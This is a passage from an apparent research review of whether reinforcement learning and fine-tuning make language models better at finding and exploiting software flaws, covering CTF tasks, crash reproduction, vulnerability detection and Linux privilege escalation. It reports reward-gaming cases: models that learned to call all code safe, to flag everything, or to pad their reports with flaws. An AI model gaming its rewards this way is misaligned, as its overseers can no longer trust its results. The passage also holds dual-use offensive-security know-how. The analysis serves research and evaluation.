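The reward curves for Random-Crypto partly separate these. The share of attempts whose code ran without error rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. Answers in the right format rose from 40% to nearly 80% within 50 steps. Valid tool calls stayed at about 95% throughout. Correct flags rose gradually from 10% to 30% over the whole run. Weighted by their reward values, correct flags added about 0.20 to the average reward, working code 0.09 and formatting 0.04. Since correct flags kept rising long after working code and formatting had levelled off, improvements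 in code and formatting can't explain the whole gain.

Much of the transfer may come from the model learning to wait for a script's output before answering. Early in training, it often wrote a valid script and gave an invented answer in the same message, which ended the attempt before the script could run. Waiting for the output turns such failures into successes without any new knowledge of cryptography, and the same habit would help on any picoCTF puzzle that a short script can solve.

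Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the effect of presentation by grading a small model's mathematics answers in two ways. The strict grade required the right answer inside the expected tags, and the lenient one required only the right answer. A short training run raised the strict score from 5% to 17.5% and tag use from 9% to 53%, while the lenient score changed much less. About 86% of the change they measured in the model's internal features came in the first 50 steps, much like the early gains in Random-Crypto. A further 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30% to 41%, so longer training improved the mathematics. Security researchers could do the same by checking whether the correct flag appears anywhere in the agent's output, as well as whether the agent submitted it properly.

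To tell greater reliability from new skill, researchers give both models many more attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the model solves a certain cipher on 2% of attempts before training and 30% after.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
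| 2% | 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |

With eight attempts, the trained model leads by 79 points, but with 256 the lead almost disappears. The untrained model could already solve the cipher, and training made it succeed more often. If the untrained model's success rate had been 0.1% per attempt, a large gap would remain at 256 attempts, and we could reasonably say the training had made a new task solvable.

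*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible for it. New ability therefore has to mean success within a budget of attempts at which the earlier model practically always fails. Establishing that the earlier model fails this reliably takes many attempts. A model that fails eight times out of eight could still have a success rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. After 256 straight failures the limit is 1.2%, and after 1,024 it is 0.3%.

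Muzsai and colleagues tested at most eight attempts per challenge, so the whole rise on Random-Crypto could come from the model solving more reliably what it could already solve. Testing the untrained model 256 times on each of the 50 challenges would take 12,800 attempts, not many more than the training run took.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers have argued about this since Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which includes execution-rewarded training. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters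 led by about nine points at 128 attempts. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to produce correct solutions that its base model could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve, a view that became known as sharpening.

By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model beat its base model by a clear margin, however many attempts the two were given. If this holds for security, the models that learned from other models' recordings in CTF-Dojo may have gained abilities they would not have found through their own practice.

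One objection is that pass@k rewards luck, since a model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a correct answer only if a judge model also accepted the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model beat the base model at every k up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had checked for luck by hand. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in one set of school mathematics. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

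A model given many attempts may pass a test by luck. This is unlikely in CTF exercises, because a random flag is hard to guess even with many attempts. It is more likely in tests that ask for a crash, because oracles sometimes accept the wrong crash. If 1% of attempts trigger an unintended crash that the oracle accepts, a model that never finds the intended flaw will still pass about 92% of tests when given 256 attempts at each. Tests that allow many attempts therefore need a stricter oracle than tests that allow one.

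Overall scores can also hide changes in which problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues compared the base and trained models' successes problem by problem, with thousands of attempts in most comparisons. After training, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 problems it had not solved before and no longer solved 175 that it had. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both the base model and the trained one reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. This supports the sharpening view for most problems, but the 48 gains still need explaining.

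Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the losses come from continuing to practise on problems the model can already solve. Once a problem has produced one success in eight attempts, its pass@256 is close to 100%, so further practice can barely raise it and makes the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, but their method gives each failure a negative reward, which discourages the failed approaches and makes others more likely. A falling pass@256 therefore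 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

The sharpening view still has support. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. Its score on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They conclude that the model had the knowledge from the start. For most of the problems it clearly did, but because the base model could already solve 94.5% of them, the test left little room to detect new knowledge. In a blog post about their own experiments, Yuan, Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of sharpening results in general, arguing that the gap between the base and trained models closes only on tasks where the base model already does well.

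Better evidence for new ability comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining them. The model could then handle combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

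In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a symbol-rewriting puzzle. They made some problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of the same difficulty within 16 attempts. They found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task that involved simplifying logic circuits.

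They also trained a model to copy its own successful attempts, which is equivalent to execution-filtered fine-tuning. This model improved faster than the GRPO version at first, then stalled. It also copied the invalid steps in those attempts, while the GRPO version learned from its failures to avoid such steps. Results from execution-filtered fine-tuning may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can do, at least when the model is trained on its own attempts.

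Sharpening is also hard to distinguish from new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the attack about once in 27,000 attempts (0.6²⁰). If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The model has learned no new kind of step, yet an attack that was practically impossible has become feasible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities in mathematics this way.

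Security agents use tools over many rounds, a case Yue and colleagues left open. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a search tool and questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. Their design is close to the fair test described above. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter base model with GRPO on 200 problems and another on expert solutions to the same problems. Each version then made 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions.

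The base model solved 77 questions, the GRPO version 81 and the imitating version 73. With a single attempt, the GRPO version did slightly worse than the base model. It pulled ahead only with more attempts, which is the opposite of sharpening. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training extended what the agent can do. But the GRPO version gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. On mathematics problems that the training should not have affected, the same model gained three and lost three. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two kinds of training, since the GRPO version solved nine questions that the imitating version missed and missed only one that the imitating version solved.

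These results are easier to reconcile if the answer depends on what the model knows before training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports lasting gains at large k only when the model had already mastered the component skills. Those skills may not be enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen only one way of reasoning improved with it and then levelled off, while a model that had seen two learned which to use. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models that could reliably perform every step could still fail to improve if they never completed a whole solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combined task was enough to start the learning. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and puzzles, so it may not hold for the largest models or for security.

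Qu proposes testing the base model on whole tasks and on their separate steps before training. For the lending library's missing permission check, the steps might be to find the rule about who may waive a fine, locate the server code that handles the request, and send that request from a borrower's account. A model that can do each step but rarely completes the attack could benefit from any training that makes it better at long tasks, including training on crashes. Training on crashes is much less likely to help a model that can't work out the rule.

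## From memory-safety bugs to logic bugs and other classes

Security training generalizes across bug classes in the strictest sense if a model trained only on crashes, with rewards based on execution, gets better at finding flaws that never cause a crash. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would count the logic bugs the same model finds before and after such training.

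AnonVul, a benchmark from Yang and colleagues, already provides suitable test tasks. It spans 36 bug classes and nine programming languages, and offers every flaw in two settings. One gives the agent only the running application and the access an attacker would start with, and the other adds a read-only copy of the source code. The setting with source code would be a fairer test, because crash training mostly teaches a model to read code, and a model that fails without the source may only be bad at probing websites.

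The most similar experiments differ from this design in important ways. Some train the model to repair bugs instead of finding them, or to imitate a stronger model. Others reward a written verdict without running any code.

### Repairing flaws in other languages

The closest experiment that checks its training data by execution is CyberForge, the repair study by Lbath and colleagues. Language-model agents inserted flaws into real C and C++ projects, often by weakening an existing check. For example, Google's JPEG compressor Guetzli checks that the JPEG format allows the length each segment of a file declares, and that the file contains that many bytes. CyberForge removed the second check, so a short file that declares a long segment makes the program read past the end of its memory.

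An inserted flaw entered the training set only if the project's tests still passed and an attack triggered the flaw in the altered program but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 qualified, across 80 projects and 63 bug classes. Two teacher models then worked on the flaws, and the team fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on the recordings that passed the oracle. The teachers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which supplied 1,194 recordings, and the largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, which supplied 880.

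The team tested each student on 150 C and C++ repairs from the benchmark SEC-bench and on 230 repairs from PatchEval, another benchmark, in the three languages absent from training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, using the stricter of PatchEval's two criteria. E4B is the smallest student.

| Student | Teacher | C and C++ | Go, JavaScript and Python | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
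| E4B | Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 → 10.7 (+4.7) | 2.6 → 5.2 (+2.6) | 0.55 |
| E4B | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 → 9.3 (+3.3) | 2.6 → 9.1 (+6.5) | 1.97 |
| 12B | Gemma 4 31B | 8.7 → 16.0 (+7.3) | 3.9 → 6.1 (+2.2) | 0.30 |
| 12B | GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7 → 16.7 (+8.0) | 3.9 → 12.8 (+8.9) | 1.11 |
| 31B | Itself | 58.0 → 64.7 (+6.7) | 12.2 → 12.4 (+0.2) | 0.03 |
| 31B | GPT-5.4-mini | 58.0 → 72.7 (+14.7) | 12.2 → 14.8 (+2.6) | 0.18 |

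Every student model improved on both tests, and Lbath and colleagues conclude that the models learned general concepts rather than facts about particular languages. The two results for the 31B model make this less certain. Learning from its own successful repairs raised its score in the new languages by 0.2 points, or less than one of the 230 tasks, while learning from GPT-5.4-mini raised it by 2.6 points, or about six tasks. The first method produced almost no transfer, and it is much closer to execution-rewarded training, in which a model also has no teacher to copy.

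The contrast is suggestive but inconclusive. If we treat the scores as independent, each gain has a standard error of about three points, so neither is clearly different from zero. On PatchEval's looser criterion, which requires only that the repair block the known attack, the gap between the two versions shrinks to 0.8 points (gains of 1.3 and 2.1).

The self-taught result is also compatible with good transfer. Self-teaching multiplied the model's odds of success in C and C++ by about 1.33. The same multiple in the new languages would have raised its score from 12.2% to 15.6%, and a test this size would often miss a gain of 3.4 points. By the same calculation, full transfer from GPT-5.4-mini's lessons would have added about nine points instead of 2.6, so that transfer was probably only partial.

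In the new languages, only the two smaller students of GPT-5.4-mini improved by three standard errors or more, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Their teacher was far stronger than either of them.

### Whether the students were copying their teacher

In the new languages, the 12B student of GPT-5.4-mini nearly matched its teacher's score of 13.0%, as we would expect if the student had picked up its teacher's general way of working. The smallest student of the same teacher improved by more points in languages it hadn't trained on than in C and C++, which would be odd if it had mainly learned about C and C++ flaws.

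Lbath and colleagues' findings on how the students behaved on the C and C++ tasks fit this explanation. Before training, the 12B model typically made edit after edit without testing any of them. It tested a repair after making it on only 20.7% of tasks. Training raised that to 82.7%, but the model's success rate on the tasks where it tested a repair stayed about the same. Its whole gain in C and C++ came from reaching that step more often. A habit of testing repairs would also help the model repair Python, even if it had learned nothing new about security.

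The students also copied habits that have little to do with skill. GPT-5.4-mini writes and tests a change in one command on 51% of its turns, while the untrained models do so on 7 to 11%. Its 12B student went from 7% to 55% and its 31B student from 9% to 22%. Gemma's students of the same sizes didn't pick up the habit. After training, the smallest student of GPT-5.4-mini solved 14 tasks in C and C++, all of which its teacher could also solve, but it no longer solved any of the nine it had solved before.

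Imitation explains less of the 31B model's improvement. It already tested its repairs on 92.7% of tasks, and under GPT-5.4-mini its success rate on those tasks rose by ten points. It also solved ten C and C++ tasks that neither it nor its teacher had solved before. Some of these successes may be luck, since a model can fail a task once and solve it the next time, but a large model may well have learned something about repair beyond its teacher's habits.

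Even a large, clean gain on PatchEval would not establish the strict claim, because a repair task starts with a known flaw. In the lending library example, somebody would already have noticed that borrowers can waive their own fines, which is what a bug-finder has to work out.

A new language also doesn't necessarily bring a new bug class. Most of PatchEval's flaws are probably not buffer overflows, because Go, JavaScript and Python manage memory automatically. But we can't tell from one score for all of them whether a student learned to repair missing permission checks or only simpler flaws, such as path traversal.

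Out-of-bounds reads, off-by-one errors, null pointers and unchecked copies made up 57% of the training set, which also included at least eight access-control or privilege flaws, five injection flaws and four path traversals. These flaws were a small share of the set, but because of them the result can't be called transfer from crashes alone.

### Holding bug classes out of training

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) separated the bug classes more cleanly, although they studied writing secure code instead of finding flaws in it. They asked a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, to solve ordinary Python problems while listing the flaws that might arise and how to prevent each one. They then fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, to reason the same way without being told to. They trained one version only on problems related to injection and another only on those related to memory safety,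 then had each write code for tasks from the other group.

Both versions wrote code that was correct and secure more often than the untrained model did. The size of the gains is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. The reported share of all programs that were both correct and secure is higher than the share of correct programs that were secure, which is impossible. Since all the training problems were in Python, the memory-safety group probably contained few memory errors. Injection is one of the classes with a rule that holds across many applications. The experiment is evidence that a habit of checking for what could go wrong carries over between such classes, but it didn't test flaws in an application's own rules.

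Another result from Wang and colleagues may matter more for crash training. In one variant, they told the teacher in advance which flaw each problem was likely to lead to, and its students wrote much less secure code. The teacher had skipped working out what might go wrong, so its students never saw that reasoning.

Crash training often gives the model the same kind of help. Xiaomi's tasks, for example, specify the type of error and the function where the crash should occur. A model trained on them could get better at reaching a flaw someone has described without getting better at noticing flaws on its own. If so, training on tasks where the model must look for every bug in a program, as in Brumley's, should transfer better to finding new bugs.

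In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) tested detection itself, using a 7-billion-parameter model that reads code and reports whether it is vulnerable and to which class of bug. They trained it to imitate reasoning written by two larger models, keeping only the reasoning whose final answer matched the known label. The training data covered 18 bug classes in Python and 31 in C and C++. The tests added 6 more classes in Python and 14 in C and C++, along with Java code, which was absent from training.

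The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed flaws and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. It includes one variant trained to answer without reasoning and another trained on the teachers' unfiltered reasoning.

| Training | Python, all / unseen classes | C and C++, all / unseen classes | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Answers only | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.73 |
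| Unfiltered reasoning | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.69 |

The model trained only on answers scored best on the full Python and C tests, but its performance fell sharply on unseen bug classes, as if it had memorised how flawed code tends to look. The model trained with the full method still performed well on those classes. This is encouraging for execution-rewarded training, because agents trained that way also reason at length before they act.

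However, the scores compare familiar and unfamiliar classes after training, so they don't measure how much the training added on the unfamiliar ones. A new CWE number may also describe a familiar flaw. In a separate test on whole projects, Nie and colleagues merged out-of-bounds reads and writes into one category because the official categories overlap. The Java score is also doubtful because all the Java tests came from Juliet, a suite of artificial example programs whose C and C++ part supplied training data.

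VulnLLM-R also did badly in another group's test. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same code, and counted a success only if the model found the flaw in the first and recognised its absence in the second. VulnLLM-R succeeded on 5.1% of attempts, compared with 7.5% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model with no security training. In about 90% of attempts, VulnLLM-R reported no flaw in either version. The test used C and C++, which VulnLLM-R had trained on, so a good score on unseen bug classes in one benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee even ordinary performance in another.

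### Rewards for a correct report

Several teams have tried training models to detect bugs with reinforcement learning but without running code, which would avoid the shortage of oracles for logic bugs. The simplest reward, given for a correct verdict, works poorly.

Nie and colleagues trained VulnLLM-R further with GRPO and gave the most credit for naming the right bug class. The model got worse and increasingly reported that vulnerable code was safe. They suspect the reward was at fault, because calling code vulnerable earned full credit only if the model also named the right class, which made "safe" the easier answer. When Li and colleagues rewarded their model for naming the right class, it learned to call everything safe.

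*Graph Is the Verifier* reports the opposite drift in its model, VulAgentRL, which it tests on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. When rewarded for the verdict alone, the model called both functions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs. A model that attacks a real program can't succeed by defaulting to either verdict, because neither will make the program crash.

VulAgentRL's full reward gives 60% of the credit for the verdict, 20% for the bug class and 20% for evidence from a map of the code. The model can query this map to see which functions call each other and how data moves between them. A 7-billion-parameter model judged both functions in a pair correctly 6.6% of the time before training, 26.4% after copying a teacher, and 37.8% after reinforcement learning with the full reward. It reached 27.7% when only the verdict was rewarded and 28.9% when the bug class was rewarded too, so most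 of the improvement from reinforcement learning came with the credit for evidence. The trained model also made 4.3 queries per function instead of 7.6.

The reinforcement-learning stage raised the score from 24.8% to 30.2% on a separate test of 648 functions from 217 other projects. That is about half the gain on the main test, which also used projects absent from training. Neither test held out a bug class, so these results can't show transfer between classes.

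They do suggest a way to train on logic bugs directly. A missing permission check can appear in such a map as a route from a user's request to a protected action with no check along the way. But the teacher model that supplies the reference evidence would have to identify the action as one that needs protection.

### From smart contracts to ordinary software

The security company depthfirst has reported transfer in the other direction, from logic bugs to flaws in general. Its *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning* describes dfs-mini1, a model built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. depthfirst trained the model on past audits of smart contracts, where many flaws lie in a contract's financial logic. The reward depended on how many of the known flaws the model reported, and did not require it to demonstrate an attack.

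The company says the model also improved "considerably" on an internal set of past vulnerabilities in other kinds of software, with an agent harness not used in training. The company gives no figures.

Depthfirst discloses that its model learned to report many more flaws per task as training went on. The public smart-contract benchmark it used counts the flaws a model finds and ignores false alarms, so longer lists raise the score. If the internal benchmark counts the same way, some of the transfer may just be more guessing. Even if the gain is real, it may not hold in reverse. Missing input checks may be easy to find for a model trained on financial rules, but training on input checks may not prepare a model for financial rules.

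### Tracing data and inferring intent

Training on crashes could help a model find logic bugs because both searches involve some of the same work. In Guetzli, the model has to notice that the code never compares the declared length with the bytes available, and in the lending library, it has to notice that no check limits requests to people on the staff list. depthfirst attributes its own result to practice in following untrusted data and spotting missing checks.

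Results from Li and colleagues give some support for generalization across bug classes. They trained Qwen3-4B on C and C++ code, rewarding it for finding the flaw, locating it and explaining its cause, as scored by a judge model. The share of successful attempts rose from 7.5% to 22.6%. The trained model beat much larger ones on use-after-free bugs, double frees (releasing the same memory twice) and race conditions.

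In these classes, no single line looks wrong. A program may free memory in one function and use it in another, so the model has to track what happens in between. A shop that accepts the same gift card twice has the same kind of flaw. A model that gets better at tracking the state of a block of memory might also get better at tracking the balance on a card.

The argument against transfer is that tracing can't reveal a bug without a rule to compare the result with. The altered Guetzli breaks a rule set by the programming language, but a model has to infer that borrowers may not waive their own fines, and training on crashes never requires that kind of inference.

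Li and colleagues found that every model they tested, including their own, did poorly on improper access control. Their explanation is that these flaws consist of something missing, which a model can recognise only if it understands what the developers meant to protect. That is plausible, but their data may simply have contained few such flaws, since they are much less common in C and C++ code than memory errors.

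However, intent can sometimes be inferred from the code. If nine staff actions check the user's role and the tenth doesn't, the tenth is suspicious, and the name "waive_fine_as_staff" implies that only staff should be able to use the function. Language models learn many such conventions from code before any security training. The logic bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found show that a language model can sometimes infer enough about intent to find such bugs, regardless of which training gave it that ability. Crash training might then help with logic bugs just by making a model search more thoroughly and give up less easily.

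The failures that Yang and colleagues studied are consistent with both arguments. Missing the relevant rule was the most common cause, but about 880 failures had other causes, and better tracing or more persistence could have prevented some of them.

The evidence makes transfer among classes with general rules, such as memory errors and injection, fairly plausible. Transfer to flaws in an application's own rules is much less certain and probably has a ceiling. Suppose a model works out the right rule on 40% of tasks and, when it does, completes the attack half the time. It succeeds on 20% of tasks (0.4 × 0.5). If crash training raises the completion rate to 75%, the model succeeds on 30% of tasks. Better tracing can't raise that above 40% unless the model also gets better at working out rules.

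Researchers could measure the two skills separately with AnonVul, because Yang and colleagues wrote down the rule that each flaw violates. They could test a model before and after crash training, both with and without the rule in the task description. If the training helps only when the model has the rule, it has taught tracing but not intent. If it helps about as much without the rule, the main objection to crash-to-logic transfer is wrong.

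## Unseen codebases, systems and agent harnesses

A familiar type of bug can appear in code that is new to the model. There are several degrees of newness, and success at one doesn't imply success at the next.

### How new the code is

Suppose a model has trained on crashes in an open-source image library. The easiest test is another bug in the same library, where the model may already know which inputs reach which parser and what mistakes the programmers tend to make. A harder test uses a font library absent from the security training, but the model has probably read that library's source code, bug reports and patches during pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned from a huge body of text. Only software newer than that text is wholly unfamiliar. The environment can also be new, for example if the image library runs on another operating system or on a device where the model has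 no debugger.

An attack on a known flaw may need to be adapted before it works on another version of the same program. *CROSSPLOIT* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tried published attacks on Python web software against earlier versions that vulnerability databases did not list as affected. The study confirmed the flaw in 149 such versions, but the original attack worked unchanged on only 22 (15%). The best of 18 combinations of model and agent harness adapted the attack to 58.3% of the other 127. The study tested existing models, so it measures how much difficulty a change of version adds, not the effect of training.

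Researchers usually pick held-out test tasks at random. With OSS-Fuzz bugs, a random split mostly tests a model on new bugs in projects it has trained on, because most bugs come from projects with many bugs. CyberGym, for example, has about eight bugs per project. If a random split puts 90% of bugs in the training set, the chance that a test bug from a project with eight bugs has none of the other seven in training is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Even if only half the bugs go to training, the chance is below 1% (0.5⁷). To test a model on new projects, researchers have to hold out whole projects, and to test it on wholly unfamiliar software, they also need a cut-off date.

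Holding out whole projects also keeps near-duplicates of training bugs out of the test set. Ding and Wu found 44 CyberGym tasks in which the developers' patch fixed one piece of faulty code but left a similar piece elsewhere in the program. In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, two functions stepped through data from the card without properly checking its length, and the developers fixed them at different times. A random split could put one of these bugs in the training set and the other in the test set.

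### When training and test share a source

CyberGym has four levels of help. At the lowest, the model gets only the vulnerable source code. The usual level adds a description of the flaw, the next adds the original crash report, and the highest adds the patch and the repaired program. ARVO, a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs, supplies 1,368 of the tasks, and the other 139 come directly from OSS-Fuzz.

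Xiaomi's security training tasks also come from OSS-Fuzz, so its models may have trained on some of the bugs in CyberGym, or on other bugs in the same projects. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 94.0% on CyberGym and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash 95.1%, compared with 40.0% for the previous generation's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. *MiMo-V2.6* describes at length how the team kept published solutions out of its coding tasks, for example by deleting later versions from a project's history, but it doesn't mention removing CyberGym's bugs or projects from the security tasks.

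By a rough estimate, memorising exact repeats could explain at most nine points of the 54-point rise on CyberGym. Security made up 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks, or about 63 of the 1,568 in each step, which comes to about 1,900 tasks over the 30 steps in the published timeline. If the team drew them at random from 20,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, a low reading of the "tens of thousands" available, about 9% of CyberGym's tasks would have appeared in training.

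The actual overlap could be much larger, because the bugs that are easiest to rebuild for training are probably the ones ARVO could rebuild too. The estimate also counts only identical bugs and leaves out any OSS-Fuzz bugs in earlier training stages. Under the same assumptions, a project with 25 bugs in the pool would have had a more than 90% chance of contributing at least one to training. CyberGym therefore can't show whether these models' skill extends to new projects.

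The rise could have other causes. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is an older model rather than the same model before its security training, and the newer models also had far more training in coding. Xiaomi's team corrected CyberGym's environments with the method it had used to build its training tasks, which probably made the test more like the training. Scores on the corrected version aren't directly comparable with those on the original.

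The team's smaller experiment is a cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on recordings from MiMo, then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 crash-reproduction tasks. The GRPO stage alone raised the model's score on an in-house crash test from 31.3% to 47.0%. But the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the team doesn't state whether the projects differ, so the model may have improved only on new bugs in projects it had trained on. Xiaomi has released the model and the tasks, so other researchers could repeat the training without tasks from CyberGym's 188 projects and see how much of the gain on CyberGym remains.

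Errors in CyberGym also complicate such comparisons. In November 2026, Ding and Wu checked whether each task's description, patch and program versions matched the bug in the original crash report. They found a mismatch in 338 tasks (22.4%). The table shows how GLM-5.3 did on tasks with and without a mismatch.

| Problem with the task | Tasks | Passed the two-version check | Passed by triggering the intended bug |
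|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Repaired version still has a bug that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and patch both concern another bug | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Description alone is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Patch alone is unrelated | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

Counting only the intended bug lowers the overall score by 6.6 points. This removes the 89 passes that triggered the wrong bug and ten whose crashes gave too little evidence to judge. Language models made most of the task labels, but human reviewers who checked a sample of 90 without seeing the labels changed only two. The scores come from a single run of one model.

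An error of this size can't explain a rise of 54 points, but it could hide a modest transfer effect or look like one. The 110 tasks that describe the wrong bug might help to detect leaked answers. A model is unlikely to reproduce a bug that its instructions don't mention, unless it finds the bug by chance or has seen it before. If training on OSS-Fuzz raised the rate of intended crashes on these tasks much more than on the others, memorisation would be a likely cause.

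### New machines with familiar weaknesses

Generating the training systems with a program is another way to control what a model has seen. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) does this for Linux privilege escalation, in which a user with an ordinary account tries to gain the powers of the administrator, called root. Success is easy to check automatically.

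Their generators produced machines with ten families of weakness. In one family, the root password is easy to guess. In another, a scheduled task with root privileges runs a script that any user can edit. Details such as passwords and file names vary between machines.

The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on recordings of a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They compared recordings made with and without the solution in DeepSeek's instructions. Models trained on the recordings made without the solution gained root on 73.2% of new machines from the same families, compared with 65.2% for models trained on the recordings made with it. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in secure coding.

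The team then trained the model, now called PrivEsc-LLM, with a variant of GRPO. The model made eight attempts at each machine, each with up to 20 rounds of commands and results. It earned the main reward for gaining root, with a bonus of up to 0.1 for doing so quickly, and lost 0.05 if it issued an invalid command to its tools.

In the final test, each model made ten attempts at each of 12 machines from an existing benchmark, with the same tools and 20-round limit.

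| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 49 of 120 (40.8%) |
| After fine-tuning on recordings | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 112 of 120 (93.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 of 120 (100%) |

These figures come from the November 2026 revision. The first version, *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), appeared in March and reported 95.8% for PrivEsc-LLM and 97.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

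Although the test machines were held out of training, ten of the 12 have weaknesses from the trained families. The team kept the benchmark's passwords, file names and similar details out of training, so the model couldn't repeat a memorised answer, but it had practised the same kind of attack many times. The eleventh machine lets any user act as root without a password, and the untrained model could already solve it.

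Only the twelfth machine has a weakness from a family that the team withheld entirely. Its user can control Docker, a program that runs other software in isolated containers, and must use it to take control of the whole machine. PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in every attempt on the other eleven machines but in only two of ten on this one, compared with none of ten before reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had made no difference, two successes in twenty attempts would still both have fallen in the ten made after it about a quarter of the time.

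Normann and colleagues conclude that transfer holds within families but not across them. Transfer within families is well supported, but the evidence against transfer across them comes from one machine, and the failures there suggest a narrower explanation. In every failed attempt, the model noticed that it had access to Docker and usually became root inside a container, but it didn't manage to get from the container to the host machine. It had apparently learned to inspect a system and spot a way in, but lacked some knowledge specific to Docker. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with no such training, succeeded in all ten attempts, so the same training might transfer better in a model that already knows more.

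Too much training made the model worse on new machines, even within the familiar families. The team trained versions with four different rewards and tested each every 100 steps on newly generated machines. Success on these machines peaked between steps 200 and 400 and then fell, while success on the training machines stayed high. It fell most, from 90% to 75% by step 1,000, when the reward included a bonus for using fewer rounds. Models trained with that bonus often tried a familiar attack before looking for any sign that it would work. Each score comes from 100 attempts and the peak is the best of ten scores, so a drop of a few points could be chance, but a 15-point drop is unlikely to be.

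### Finding the right file in an unfamiliar repository

Without the description that a crash-reproduction task supplies, someone looking for a flaw in an unfamiliar repository first has to work out where to look. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) at the network-equipment company Cisco trained three small models for this step. Each model is given a general description of a bug class and can run up to 15 read-only commands before naming the files it predicts contain the flaw.

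The main part of the reward depends on how well the model's list of files matches a known answer, and smaller parts encourage correct tool use. The training never runs the vulnerable program, so it doesn't count as execution-rewarded in the sense used here.

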